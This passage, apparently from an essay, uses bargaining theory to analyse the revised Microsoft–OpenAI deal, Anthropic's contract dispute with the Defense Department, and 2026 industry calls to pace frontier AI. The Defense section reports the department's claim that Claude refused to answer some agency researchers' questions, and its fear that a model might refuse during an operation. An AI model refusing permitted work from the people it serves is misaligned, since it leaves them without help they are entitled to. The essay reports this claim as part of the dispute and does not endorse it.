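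The rival explanation is that OpenAI's fallback was improving. Microsoft had been its exclusive cloud provider, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services before the April terms. In Nash's solution, a party with a better fallback gets better terms, and OpenAI did win the right to sell through any cloud provider. But a stronger OpenAI had no obvious reason to give up a clause that could only help it. The most likely explanation is a trade in which OpenAI used its better fallback to get out of exclusivity and gave up the clause in return.

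Courts can enforce this contract, so it is weak evidence of whether a bargain would hold without them. Still, some of its features would help it hold. OpenAI's products still ship first on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them, and customers would notice if they appeared elsewhere first. Fast growth would bring OpenAI to the payment cap sooner, after which it would no longer owe Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would still gain from that growth because, as The Decoder observes, it now profits mainly as a large shareholder. If Microsoft damaged OpenAI, it would lose part of its own investment, and the loss would be greater the more OpenAI had grown.

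The licence ends in 2032, which gives each company a reason to improve its fallback before then. Microsoft can build its own models, and OpenAI can find other partners. They may reopen the terms sooner, since they rewrote them twice in six months.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks to renew it broke down over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department replied that the law and its own policies already covered both. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms.

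That last fact largely explains why the talks failed. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the department without limits and 90 with them, and a rival's model is worth 95 without limits. The department would rather switch than accept the limits, even though Claude is the better model. Anthropic could afford to walk away too. It went public in November in what The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* calls a record-breaking debut. Because both sides had good fallbacks, a deal offered little surplus.

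The two sides also had trouble with verification. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But a company without access to a delivered model probably can't see how the military uses it either, so it couldn't check whether the department kept to a written limit. A limit trained into the model would not need checking. It would be what Patell and Guest, writing about rival states, call a foreclosure guarantee.

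The department could least accept the kind of guarantee that would have made the limits believable to Anthropic, because it saw that guarantee as the danger. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a violation of its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's concern that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. From the department's point of view, such a refusal is an irreversible breach, because switching suppliers the next day would not undo the harm.

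None of this explains what the government did next. It could have bought from another supplier, but President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went beyond the supply-chain label and the ban on federal use, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these steps and calls the record the government submitted to justify them "slim".

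One possible reason for punishing Anthropic is to deter other suppliers from insisting on limits. Suppose the department loses 20 by punishing Anthropic and would lose 8 for each later supplier that insists on limits. The punishment is worthwhile if it deters three of them, because that avoids a loss of 24. This is the logic of reputation in a repeated game, except that the later players are different companies. It would also explain why neither side wanted to concede a point that mattered little to a single contract. A precedent on limits becomes more valuable as the military relies more on AI.

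The rival explanation is retaliation for what Anthropic said in public. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. In September, two of three appeals judges in Washington rejected that explanation for the other designation, holding that it followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Deterrence and retaliation are hard to tell apart from outside, because a public punishment serves both purposes.

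The two rulings rest on different statutes, so both can stand. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation. Under the narrower one, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but contractors don't have to remove it unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The department had planned to end its own use by September 30. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling. The company can also expect to outlast the officials it quarrelled with, which makes waiting for better terms more attractive than giving in.

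### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on common limits with government support. Governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states such as China.

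*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower AI development within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Anthropic's Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

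Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm may be willing to pace only if it expects its rival to, fits these statements best. In that situation each company wants to know what the others will do, so talk is more useful than it would be if each were tempted to defect regardless. Each company still needs some way to check what the others are doing, which is why Amodei put evaluators first.

The checking has only partly begun. Six METR staff have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but argues that they have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

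On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had gone further on its own. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring this kind of wait and recommends 60 to 90 days.

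How much a wait slows progress depends on how long each model takes to build. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model and can make no progress without the previous model's help. A 14-day wait stretches each cycle to 104 days and lowers the pace by 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days lowers it by 40 to 50%. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models can keep working during the wait.

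The six-week delay may have hurt Anthropic more. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

Google has meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models, the last on November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases are weak evidence of racing, because Google had probably begun work on at least some of the models before Amodei's appeal. Their release dates therefore don't show whether it sped up or slowed down afterwards. The lag between starting work on a model and releasing it can hide secret racing, and it also prevents a company that has slowed down from proving it by its releases.

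Antitrust enforcers might also refuse to let the companies formally agree to coordinate their pace, according to The Business Times. Courts might then forbid the bargain instead of merely declining to enforce it. Anthropic has also promised little that others could hold it to. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A law would solve both problems, and Punto Informatico considers one more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, though Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

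A less flattering explanation is that a common speed limit suits whoever is in front. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the appeal. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, argues that rules for frontier companies would let existing ones keep newcomers out. Self-interest explains the support of OpenAI and xAI less well if they were behind, but endorsing an essay required almost nothing of them. The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity, since it came after the sale of shares and gave rivals time to catch up.

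The two explanations imply different behavior if Anthropic lost its lead to a rival. It would still want a speed limit, perhaps more than before, if it feared the race itself, but it would have little use for one if its aim had been to protect its position.
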